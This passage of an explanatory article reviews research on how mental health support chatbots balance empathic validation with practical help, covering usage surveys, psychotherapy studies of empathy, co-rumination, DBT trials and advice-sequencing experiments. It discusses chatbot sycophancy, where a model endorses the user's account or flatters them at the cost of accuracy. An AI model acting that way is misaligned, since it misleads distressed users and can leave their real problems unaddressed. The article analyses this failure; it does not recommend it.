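# Empathic validation and practical help in mental health and support chatbots

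## What validation and practical help mean, and who turns to chatbots for them

Empathic validation and practical help are two ways of responding to a person in distress. Validation means telling the person that their feeling is understandable given their situation or history. Practical help is specific advice, information, planning or referral that the person can act on. Counsellors, crisis-line volunteers and friends have long given both. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have also sought both from chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text and generates each reply anew.

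Research on conversations with support chatbots draws on counselling psychology, surveys of users and tests of the chatbots. Two failures recur in this research: a chatbot can offer warm words in place of action the person needed, and it can give advice before anyone has established what is wrong.

### Six replies to one message

Suppose a user types late one evening: "My manager criticised me in front of my colleagues today and it was completely unfair. I've slept badly for two weeks and I can't face work tomorrow."

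A validating reply would be, "After a public dressing-down and two weeks of bad sleep, it makes sense that you dread tomorrow." It names a feeling and ties it to facts the user supplied, without taking a position on whether the manager's criticism was fair.

Endorsement goes beyond validating a person's feelings to agreeing with their account of causes, blame or facts. A chatbot that says "You're right, that was unfair, and your manager is the problem" is endorsing the user's account, but it has heard only one side of one meeting and has no basis for the verdict. Endorsement and validation are easy to confuse because both sound warm. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the difference in *What Users Cannot See* and scored the two separately. They counted naming the user's feelings as understandable as validation, and agreeing with the user's explanation of events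 or judgement of other people as endorsement. Endorsement is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Reassuring someone means telling them that what they fear is untrue or will not happen, as in "Your colleagues will have forgotten it by tomorrow." This may well be true, but the chatbot cannot know that, and the user may take it to mean that the worry was silly.

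Inquiry means asking questions to find out what happened, what the person wants and how serious the situation is. Here a chatbot might ask, "What did your manager say, and was something already keeping you awake before today?" The question about sleep matters because the bad sleep began well before the meeting. The quarrel at work could explain the whole message, or it could be the latest trouble in a longer depression.

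Practical help includes advice and referral. Advice gives the user something to do: "You could email your manager tonight and ask for ten minutes in private tomorrow, so you can hear the criticism properly and answer it." Referral directs the user to human help, such as a clinician, a crisis line or someone they trust: "Two weeks of bad sleep is a good reason to call your doctor, and you could do that in the morning."

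Researchers use the term "empathy tactic" for a single identifiable move in a supportive reply, such as paraphrasing, validating, questioning or advising. Replies usually combine several tactics.

### How comfort and help combine, and how one displaces the other

A short reply can both validate a person's feelings and offer practical help with their situation: "It makes sense that you dread tomorrow after that. Do you want to work out what to say to your manager, or tell me more about what happened first?" Users already get both from a single chatbot. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts and comments from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Posters described getting comfort, validation, steps to follow and help understanding their state of mind, and some had ChatGPT draft messages for conversations they were dreading.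 The forum also contained complaints that ChatGPT affirmed whatever people told it. People who post about ChatGPT on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users, and the models have changed since, so the study is better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is.

Displacement happens when a user gets either validation or practical help and the conversation ends before they get the other. For example, a user reads three kind sentences, feels a little better, types "thanks, that helps" and puts the phone down. At nine the next morning the user's manager is still angry, the user has slept four hours, and nobody has called a doctor. This failure is hard to notice because the relief was real, so the conversation would count as a success in satisfaction ratings.

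Advice can end a conversation just as early. Suppose the chatbot answers the opening message with eight tips on sleep and a template for a complaint to HR. The user has not yet mentioned that this was the fifth such meeting in a month, that the criticism concerned a serious mistake, or that "can't face work" understated the problem. The tips may all be sound and still address the wrong problem. A long list that looks complete also gives the user little reason to keep explaining.

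### Kinds of chatbot

How far a designer can prevent either failure depends on how the chatbot produces its words. The oldest support chatbots are scripted. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) traces them back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, intended it only as a test of language processing and was disturbed when users credited it with real understanding. Woebot is the best-known later example. It delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought and action, through short daily dialogues and mood tracking, and it selected its replies from a fixed stock. In a two-week controlled trial it reduced symptoms of depression, and participants called it empathetic though repetitive. The designers of a scripted chatbot can read every sentence it will produce, but it responds poorly to anything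 they did not foresee.

Generative chatbots built for therapy learn from clinical material but compose new replies. The developers of ChatCounselor, for example, trained a language model on 260 recordings of real counselling. According to Purohit and Heuer, ChatCounselor's responses were more interactive than the lists often associated with ChatGPT. These generative systems and the scripted ones make up the purpose-built support chatbots.

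Companion apps such as Replika offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. The boundary between these apps and support products is loose. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, lists both Replika and Woebot as products marketed for mental health support.

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are built for any task, but people also use them for emotional support. Among Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, according to an Elon University survey (Shimabukuro, 2026). So most of these conversations take place in products not designed for counselling.

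### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates for adults range from one in ten to more than six in ten. Much of that spread probably comes from how the question was worded and who was asked.

The most conservative US estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), in which 10% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the category's full label as "for emotional support or advice", so the 10% includes people who wanted only advice. Companionship was a separate category, at 4%. Younger adults were much more likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports 20% for ages 18 to 29, 13% for ages 30 to 49, and 2% for those 65 and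 over.

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) reported on an Elon University survey of 4,031 adults who use the internet. It found in May 2026 that 27% used chatbots for personal, emotional or social queries. This is a much broader category, and Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* lists entertainment, relationship advice and romantic conversation among the uses it covers. The figure may therefore include people who joke with a chatbot when bored as well as people who confide in one after a bereavement.

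Ueda and colleagues found an even higher figure, although their question sounded stricter. In October 2025 they asked 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 on how many days in a typical week they used such tools "to discuss or deal with" their mental health concerns, and 35.2% said at least one day. The invitation did not mention AI, so it should not have attracted AI enthusiasts. But the respondents came from a commercial online panel that included nobody over 49, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a national estimate. Family and friends were still the usual sources of support, each named by nearly 60%.

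The highest figure comes from an early 2026 survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos. Euronews (2026) reported that more than six in ten seek mental health advice through AI, and that 45% are dissatisfied with what they get. National differences alone are unlikely to explain a result six times Pew's, and it would be unwise to rely on the figure without knowing the exact question. YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia*, with data from May 2026, used a narrower measure and found that 15% had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot.

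Some headline figures cover only people who already use AI. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who used generative AI, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. The share of all adults would be considerably lower.

In the same study, the share rose to 47.0% among participants in severe distress. Similarly, Ueda and colleagues found that respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjustment for age, income and other differences. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, who typically spent hours a week on it. Neither study establishes whether distress leads people to chatbots or heavy use makes distress worse. Either way, designers can expect people in serious trouble to be over-represented among those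 who ask for support.

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used LLMs for support. The participants found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social situations. Many had learned to recognize these limits in therapy, an opportunity that users who have never seen a therapist have not had.

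The practice is more common among young people and may be growing fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, about the same share as had received professional counselling (19.8%). RAND's previous survey found 13.1%, but its question omitted the word "stressed", which may explain part of the rise. Most users (63%) had told nobody about it. Although 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

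Pew's figure for US teenagers alone is lower. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 12% use it for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. RAND's sample runs to age 21, and its users were more often 18 or over. The questions also differ. A boy who was upset about a quarrel and asked ChatGPT how to resolve it would say yes to RAND's question, but he might not think of that as "emotional support".

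An Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland found that nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that 51% found it easy to discuss such matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports higher figures for friends (68%) and parents (61%).

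Most of these surveys combine comfort and advice in one answer, so they cannot show how many people wanted each. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries comes closer to separating them. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. That advice may not have been about feelings, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that young people turn to chatbots mainly for sympathy.

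### Terms used in testing

Surveys measure use. To learn what chatbots actually reply, researchers run tests, and a few terms recur in their reports.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation to set the model's role or rules. Chi and colleagues, for instance, used one that cast the model as a close friend and another that cast it as a licensed therapist.

The rubric, a written set of criteria for scoring a reply, has nine behaviours. A rater marks each behaviour as present or absent, then grades the strength of those present from 1 to 4.

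An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. It makes thousands of ratings affordable by replacing trained people, provided its scores match theirs.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated as κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. When a behaviour is rare, a high percentage of agreement can mean little. If two raters each find endorsement in 10% of replies and agree on 90% of all replies, kappa is only about 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

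A standardised effect size, such as Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Readers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. If d = 0.5 and scores are bell-shaped, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

A single-turn test scores one reply to one message, while a multi-turn test follows an exchange through several messages. Single-turn tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. Chi and colleagues analysed only first replies. A single-turn test can show that a reply to the message about the manager contained no advice or question, but only a multi-turn test can show whether either came later or whether the user had already left.

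## When feeling understood helps people, and when it is not enough

Psychologists studied the effects of validation and practical help in conversations between people long before chatbots existed. Feeling understood tends to calm people and bring them closer to the listener. It is much less certain that it also helps them get over what upset them, and several studies found that it did not.

### Empathy and recovery in therapy

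Most of the evidence concerns therapists. The meta-analysis *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled results from 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Clients with more empathic therapists tended to do better, with a correlation of r = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Squaring this one shows that about 8% of the variation in outcome goes along with variation in empathy.

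That share may describe a larger effect than it seems to. Suppose half of all clients improve, and half have a therapist with above-average empathy. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that 64% of clients with the more empathic therapists improved, compared with 36% of the rest. The correlation generally held across schools of therapy and kinds of problem, though its strength varied considerably between studies.

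How closely empathy correlates with outcome also depends on who rates it. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis with 3,599 clients, compared four kinds of measure. Clients' ratings of their therapist's empathy correlated with outcome at 0.32, outside observers' ratings at 0.25 and therapists' ratings of themselves at 0.20. The fourth measure, empathic accuracy, is how well a therapist can predict the way a client describes themselves. It had almost no relation to outcome (0.08), though only five results were available. Apparently, a therapist can understand a client well without the client feeling understood.

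These correlations do not establish that empathy caused the improvement. A client who is already recovering may feel warmly towards the therapist and give higher ratings. Some clients are also easier to understand than others. Early studies found that therapists showed more empathy towards clients who were brighter and less disturbed, and those clients might have done well with anyone. Mad in America quotes Elliott and colleagues (2018) as saying that empathy may depend on the client as much as on the therapist. And when the same client rates both the therapist's empathy and the success of the therapy, a generally contented client will rate both higher.

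The cleanest test would randomly assign clients to empathic or unempathic therapists, but Elliott and colleagues consider this unethical. Some researchers have used statistical models instead. In *Therapeutic empathy and recovery from depression in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema (1992) studied 185 patients and simultaneously estimated how much empathy affected recovery and how much the severity of depression affected empathy. They found that empathy had a moderate to large effect on recovery, while severity had quite a small effect on empathy. Patients who did their homework, the exercises therapists set between sessions, also recovered more, beyond the effect of empathy. The result supports the view that empathy contributes to recovery and that practical work helps separately. But such a model can account only for the influences that researchers include in it.

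Therapy by text message is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* measured how positive therapists' wording was at successive stages of treatment. At most stages, the wording predicted the client's later symptoms, while symptoms did not predict the therapist's later wording. This makes it less likely that therapists sounded more positive only because their clients were improving. However, positive wording is a poor measure of understanding, because a cheerful message can ignore everything the client wrote.

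### Experiments with validating listeners

Researchers can randomly assign people to receive validation or invalidation when a conversation lasts minutes and no treatment is at stake. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave participants either validating or invalidating responses during a stressful task. Invalidating someone means telling them that their reaction is wrong or makes no sense. Participants who received validation had less negative emotion and lower physiological arousal than the others.

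Because people were randomly assigned to the two responses, this is better evidence of causation than any correlation from therapy. But without a third group that received no feedback, it is impossible to tell whether validation calmed people or invalidation upset them. If dismissive replies do most of the harm, a chatbot should above all avoid them, and adding warmth to an already civil reply may achieve little.

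Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes later experiments on anger. Students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they were intensely angry, then described it to a researcher. Their stories involved roommates, parents, thefts and unfaithful partners. Following a flexible script, the researcher either validated the anger, with lines like "Of course you'd be angry about that", or invalidated it. The researchers tracked positive and negative feelings separately, and the university credits validation with helping the students stay positive. The researcher could validate a student's anger at a roommate without deciding whether the roommate had really behaved badly.

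Measurements taken during a session can show that a person has calmed down, but not whether a quarrel with a roommate still hurts a week later.

### Feeling better and getting over it

In two experiments by Zech and Rimé (2005), people who talked about their feelings over an upsetting event in their past recovered no better than the others, but rated the session as more beneficial. The experiments, reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, tested the common belief that talking about a bad experience brings emotional relief, and followed participants for up to two months. The comparison groups described only the facts of the event, talked about something trivial or did not talk at all. The event lost some of its emotional force in all groups.

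Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tried to explain why a conversation can feel helpful without bringing lasting relief. They argue that a memory keeps upsetting a person as long as they interpret the event the same way, and that retelling the story revives the original feeling. A kind listener relieves the distress for a time, but lasting recovery requires the person to see the event differently, which comfort alone does not bring about.

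To test the idea, the researchers recruited 89 people with an average age of 20. Each watched a distressing nine-and-a-half-minute film about girls forced into prostitution, cruelty to animals at livestock markets, and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling. These listeners were psychology students whom the researchers had privately told how to behave. Some offered comfort by listening, expressing understanding and showing sympathy. Some prompted rethinking, or "reframing", for example by pointing out that such footage had helped to change laws and close the markets, and that people are also capable of great good. Some did both, and some did neither. Two days later the participants watched the film again.

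| Listener's behaviour | Upset by film, straight after talk (1–10) | Upset by film, two days later (1–10) | Closeness to listener, straight after talk (1–7) | Benefit seen in the talk, two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

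Comfort made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, while reframing had no effect on either. But right after the talk, participants who had received comfort were more upset by the film than those who had not (7.01 against 6.23). Two days later, both that difference and the gain in closeness had disappeared. Participants whose listener had offered reframing were less upset both right after the talk and at the second viewing (5.70 against 7.08 at the second viewing, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations).

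Participants' ratings of the conversation did not match their recovery. Those who had received comfort rated it as somewhat more beneficial, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rating included whether the conversation had reduced their negative feelings, which comfort had not done. The 92% of young users who told RAND that a chatbot's advice had helped may likewise have been reporting the relief of getting a reply.

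Listeners who offered reframing in this experiment were also told to validate the participant's emotions. Even those who had to stay emotionally detached were instructed to insist that the emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before explaining how to overcome them. Listeners who offered only comfort were forbidden to give any opinion about the film. The experiment therefore compared sympathy with a combination of validation, new information and a different way of seeing the event. It cannot show which parts of that combination helped, so it does not establish that validation is useless for recovery.

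Other reasons for caution are that each group had only 20 or 21 people by the end, that a film about strangers is a much smaller burden than a divorce, and that a friend told to act detached is an odd baseline. But Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Lepore and colleagues (2004) had people watch an upsetting film and then talk to a validating listener, talk to one who challenged their view of the film, talk alone, or not talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who had not talked.

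In Nils and Rimé's experiment, participants whose friends both comforted them and helped them rethink what had upset them felt close to those friends, and were less upset two days later than participants who received only comfort. Nils and Rimé suspect that in real life comfort is suited to the period just after an event and reframing to a later one, but their experiment did not vary the timing.

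### Friends who keep returning to the problem

If a conversation brings people closer but doesn't help them recover, they have a reason to have it again. *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (Rose, 2002) introduced the term co-rumination for the habit of discussing problems at length with a friend, returning to them repeatedly, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. Rose proposed the term to reconcile studies of friendship, which had found that confiding in someone builds closeness, with studies of coping, which had found that dwelling on troubles makes people feel worse.

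Rose surveyed 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, roughly ages 8 to 15. Girls reported more co-rumination than boys, which helped to explain why they had both closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A survey at one point in time can't establish whether the co-rumination or the symptoms came first, since unhappy children may simply have more problems to discuss.

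A later study followed young people over time. According to Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007), among girls, co-rumination predicted both closer friendships and a rise in depressive and anxious symptoms. Both in turn predicted more co-rumination, so the habit could reinforce itself. Among boys, it predicted closer friendships but no rise in symptoms, which suggests that talking over problems is not harmful in itself. The results also imply that adults may overlook some girls at risk of depression because their friendships look supportive.

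The risk of co-rumination comes from repeated validation rather than from a single validating reply. Suppose the user whose manager criticised them in public comes back every evening for two weeks to go over the same meeting. Each reply could be accurate and kind, yet the user might end up feeling closer to the chatbot and no nearer to speaking to the manager. A friend would probably tire of the subject or ask what the user plans to do about it. A chatbot will do neither unless its developers have designed it to. This concern is an inference from research on schoolchildren, and conversations with a chatbot lack one element of co-rumination because the chatbot has no troubles of its own to share.

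### A year of validation, with and without techniques for change

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) combines validation with practical change. Therapists accept the client's feelings as understandable and also teach the client to act differently. Marsha Linehan developed it for suicidal people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense, unstable emotions and relationships. In a randomised trial, *Dialectical behavior therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder and drug-dependence* (1999), women who received DBT reduced their drug abuse more than women who received the usual treatment in their community. But usual treatment differs from DBT in many ways, so the trial could not show what the techniques for change contributed.

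Linehan and colleagues (2002), in *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step*, came closer to isolating them. They randomly assigned 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder to one of two treatments for a year. Eleven received DBT. The other twelve received comprehensive validation therapy, in which therapists followed a manual of DBT's main acceptance strategies but did not push directly for changes in behaviour. These twelve also took part in a 12-step programme, such as Narcotics Anonymous. All 23 women took opiate replacement medication.

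All twelve clients in the validation treatment stayed for the full year, compared with seven of eleven (64%) in DBT. Opiate use fell in both groups at first. In the last four months, according to Psychiatric Times, the women in DBT maintained their gains while opiate use rose again in the validation group. Both groups improved in social and general adjustment.

A trial of 23 people is too small to establish that validation keeps people in treatment and techniques for change keep them off heroin, though its results fit that pattern. If both treatments were equally good at keeping clients, chance alone would put all four dropouts in the DBT group about 4% of the time. If one woman had also left the validation group, the probability of at least four of the five dropouts being in the DBT group would have been about 13%. The dropouts also complicate the drug results, because women who leave a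 treatment may differ from those who stay.

The trial's design has limits that a larger sample would not fix. The medication could account for much of the early fall in opiate use in both groups. The validation group attended a 12-step programme as part of its treatment and the DBT group did not, so the groups differed in more than the techniques for change. Since both groups received validation, the trial cannot show what would have happened without it. The most useful result for designers of support chatbots may be that the treatment with perfect attendance had the worse drug results at the end, because it shows that people can keep using a service they value even as the problem that brought them there returns.

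### Matching the support to the problem

Cutrona and Russell (1990) proposed a rule for which problems call for comfort and which call for practical help, known as the optimal matching hypothesis. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* gives a general version, in which support improves coping only to the extent that its type fits the demands of the stressful event. Cutrona and Russell mainly distinguished problems by whether the person can do something about them. Those the person can control call for information and practical help, while those they can't control call for comfort. For example, someone with an overdue tax return needs to know how to file it, while someone whose father has died needs company in grief.

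Goldsmith (2010), in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, notes that studies had seldom found consistent evidence that the help people actually receive from family and friends protects them from stress. The matching hypothesis offered one explanation, which was that researchers had grouped bereaved, ill and unemployed people together and ignored whether the help suited the problem. Matching support to the problem is attractive to chatbot developers because a program could classify the problem and choose the reply.

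Later evidence does not fit this simple rule. People watching a film about concentration camps cannot do anything about them, so under the matching hypothesis they should be offered comfort. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, comfort brought closeness, but it was reframing that reduced the distress. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly object that reframing is a way of coping with feelings and has little in common with practical advice. But that means a choice between comfort and information leaves out the response that worked best in the experiment.

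Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema found that empathy and homework each contributed to recovery from the same condition, depression, in patients receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. In *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings*, Reynolds (2020) reports Tian and colleagues' view that a friend needs to feel validated whether the helper gives advice or only listens. On this view, the nature of the problem determines only what to add to validation.

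Most troubles also combine things a person can control with things they cannot. A woman who has lost her job cannot undo the redundancy, but she may have until Friday to claim a benefit. Comforting her about the job without mentioning the deadline would follow the rule for the part she cannot control, but she could miss the deadline and lose money.

People also differ in how they respond to empathy. Elliott and colleagues' 2011 review cites some evidence suggesting that highly sensitive, suspicious or poorly motivated patients do relatively badly with especially empathic and involved therapists. Fragile clients may find the usual expressions of empathy intrusive, and others find a focus on feelings foreign. A classifier based only on the problem would miss these differences. Asking whether the person can control the problem is still useful, because it draws attention to deadlines and decisions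 that a sympathetic reply could overlook.

### The person-centred reply

Person-centred therapists would say that understanding is itself real help, not a comfort that comes before it. Carl Rogers, who founded their approach, argued in 1957 that certain conditions in the relationship are necessary and sufficient for a client to change. Three of them concern the therapist, who must be genuine, empathise with the client, and accept and value them, which is called positive regard. On this view, a client who feels understood can stop defending their feelings and begin to examine them, and then finds a way forward that suits their life better than a therapist's advice would.

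In an example from Elliott and colleagues' 2011 review, Mark, a 30-year-old waiter trying to become an actor, came to therapy in a panic and said he no longer knew himself. Instead of trying to calm him, his therapist put that sense of being lost into words. His agitation gave way to sadness, and he began to talk about being torn between his acting ambitions and his wish for a settled life. Later he recognised how neglected he had felt by his successful parents. His anxiety decreased, and he decided to keep acting for a while. The therapist had not told him what to do. The case illustrates how understanding might lead to change, although we can't tell from it whether he would have done worse with advice.

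The same reply can explain some of the experimental results. Rogers distinguished sharply between empathy and sympathy and had little regard for sympathy. By one count, at least 70% of his responses addressed what an experience meant to the client, and the rest addressed the feeling. The comforting friends in Nils and Rimé's study gave sympathy for a few minutes and could not comment on the film. A person-centred therapist could reasonably say that those friends offered little of what Rogers meant by understanding, and that exploring what an event means is close to the rethinking that helped.

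In the 2002 trial, trained therapists offered validation for a year and every client stayed, but opiate use still rose towards the end. The trial was small, but it counts against the claim that acceptance is sufficient, at least for women with a severe disorder and a heroin dependence. The homework result from cognitive behavioural therapy also suggests that practical work adds something empathy does not. These studies do less to challenge the claim that empathy is necessary, mainly because none of them tested a treatment without it. The most defensible position is that feeling understood can itself contribute to change, but many people will need more.

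Person-centred therapists have stronger evidence for their claim that understanding a client takes more than using particular phrases. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined empathic reflections, in which a therapist says back what a client seems to mean or feel. Across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, the use of reflections had almost no correlation with how well therapy went (about 0.02 on average), compared with 0.28 for empathy as a quality of the therapist. The result for reflections was similar whether the researchers looked at the client's next remark or the outcome of the whole treatment.

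The method may partly explain that null result. When a study reported only that an effect was not significant, the researchers entered the effect as zero, which pulls the average down. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which could hide a benefit. Above all, the underlying studies recorded whether therapists used reflections but not how well they did so, so the effects of skilful and clumsy reflections may have cancelled out.

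Transcripts from the therapy of a client called Paula include two replies that would both count as empathic reflections, though only one left her feeling understood. Late in her therapy, Paula described becoming more assertive and worried about going too far. Her therapist summed up the balance she was trying to strike, and she agreed before the therapist had finished speaking. In an earlier session, the therapist had guessed that self-criticism lay behind her feelings of failure. Paula sighed deeply, waited almost nine seconds and said no.

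Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to treat hesitation or lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have misunderstood the client, and to correct themselves. A text chatbot cannot hear a sigh, and a long pause may only mean that the user is doing something else. It can still offer its understanding tentatively, ask whether it has understood correctly, and change course when the user answers "sort of".

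## Deciding when to listen and when to offer advice

A helper who has understood someone correctly still has to decide whether to ask more questions, keep the focus on the person's feelings or start on a solution. Counselling courses teach this decision as a procedure, and researchers have tested parts of that procedure with students, crisis counsellors and chatbots.

### Exploration, insight and action

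*Helping skills* (Hill, 2020), a textbook for students new to counselling, divides helping into three stages. In exploration, the helper listens and asks questions until the client has worked out what the problem is. In insight, the helper helps the client understand themselves more deeply. In action, the client decides what to do.

For the user whose manager criticised them in public, the chatbot would use the exploration stage to ask what the manager said and why the user was already sleeping badly. In the insight stage, the user might realise that the criticism hurt because they already feared they weren't capable of doing the job. The action stage could then address that fear as well as what to do the next day. Without the insight stage, the user might write a sensible email to the manager and be just as frightened the following week.

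Insight is the hardest stage to teach. Its skills include challenging contradictions in what the client says and interpreting, which means offering the client a new explanation for a feeling. Hill et al. report considerable but methodologically limited evidence that training in exploration skills works, and very little evidence about training in insight skills.

Exploring a person's feelings first helps with validation as well as advice. *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* reports that ENACT, a scale for rating helpers who are not mental health specialists, initially scored exploring a feeling and normalising it as separate skills. Its developers merged the two after finding that helpers normalised feelings only when they had explored them.

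The stages were never meant to run strictly in order, and the latest edition of Hill's textbook, *Helping Skills: Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action*, replaces them with more fluid goals. A client planning a conversation with the manager may mention something that means both people need to go back to exploring.

### Asking before advising

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about a change, such as drinking less. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed it, teach four basic skills. Counsellors ask open questions, which invite more than a yes or no ("What have the past two weeks been like?"). They affirm a real strength or effort ("You were exhausted and you still finished the day"). They reflect back what the person seems to mean, and they sometimes summarise several points so the person can correct any misunderstandings.

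Miller and Rollnick also warn about the "righting reflex", a helper's urge to fix a problem immediately. Someone who is undecided about what to do already knows the arguments on both sides. When a helper argues for one side, the person tends to defend the other. If a chatbot tells a user to talk to their manager, the user may explain why that is impossible, then reject further suggestions in the same way.

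*Motivational Interviewing* describes an exploring phase with little planning. A counsellor who has a good idea too early may "park" it by promising to come back to it. In the guiding phase that follows, the counsellor asks the client to consider life with and without the change and to rate how important the change is from 0 to 10.

When it is time to give information, the counsellor should ask permission and find out what the person already knows, offer a small amount of information, then ask what the person makes of it. The last question gives the person an easy way to disagree. *What to take up from the patient’s talk?*, a study of psychiatric interviews, points out that advice otherwise puts people under pressure to accept or reject it.

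A chatbot doesn't need to ask permission to give advice when the user has already requested it. If a user has just written "please tell me what to do", asking for permission would be irritating.

### Does the order matter?

Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested a sequence she had proposed in 2009: emotional support, then questions about the problem, then advice. Her first test, with European American participants, had largely supported the sequence but had not found that asking about the problem first made the advice more effective.

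The 2014 experiment had 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each read a conversation with a friend about a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job, and imagined being the person with the problem. The friend's advice on each problem was always the same. Feng varied whether the friend also gave emotional support or asked about the problem, and in what order, which produced eleven sequences. Participants rated the quality of the advice and their intention to follow it from 1 to 7.

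| What came with the advice | Quality of advice | Intention to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support before it | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Emotional support after it | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No emotional support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Inquiry before it | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Inquiry after it | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No inquiry | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Participants rated the same advice higher when support or inquiry came first. Inquiry after the advice made little difference to its rated quality. Participants also preferred the full sequence to one with inquiry before emotional support, by about half a point on each scale.

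The effect of each part is harder to isolate than it appears from the table. Two of the four sequences with emotional support before the advice also had inquiry before it, compared with only one of the four with emotional support after the advice. Some of the apparent benefit of early support may therefore come from early inquiry, and vice versa.

The friend's "emotional support" also went beyond validation to endorsement. In the conversation about pay, the friend called the frustration understandable, but added that the person had worked hard and deserved to be paid enough. Some participants may have liked the advice more because the friend had taken their side.

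On the other hand, the experiment probably underestimated the value of asking questions. In real life, the main reason to ask them is that the answers improve the advice, but in the experiment the advice stayed the same whatever the person had said.

The order worked similarly in both countries. Americans rated the quality of advice that came with emotional support higher than Chinese participants did (5.81 against 5.41), which Feng took as partly confirming her prediction that Americans would value such support more. But Americans rated the advice higher overall, by a larger margin (5.72 against 5.25), and the effect of emotional support did not differ significantly between the countries. Chinese participants may simply have used the middle of the scale more, a habit Feng mentions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their intention to follow advice given with emotional support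 or inquiry.

These findings come from imagined conversations about fairly mild problems, in which the person had more or less asked for advice. *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, by Severen, Branch and colleagues, covers real conversations, in which 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. People who received better emotional support thought better of the advice, partly because it seemed more polite. Neither study followed people to find out whether the advice solved their problems.

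### From counselling stages to training data

Hill's stages reached chatbot design mainly through ESConv, a collection of 1,053 support conversations between paid online workers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built it in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* so that language models could learn from people who had practised giving support. Of the 5,449 workers who applied to be supporters, only 425 passed the training. The workers seeking support brought a problem of their own, such as a break-up or a job crisis.

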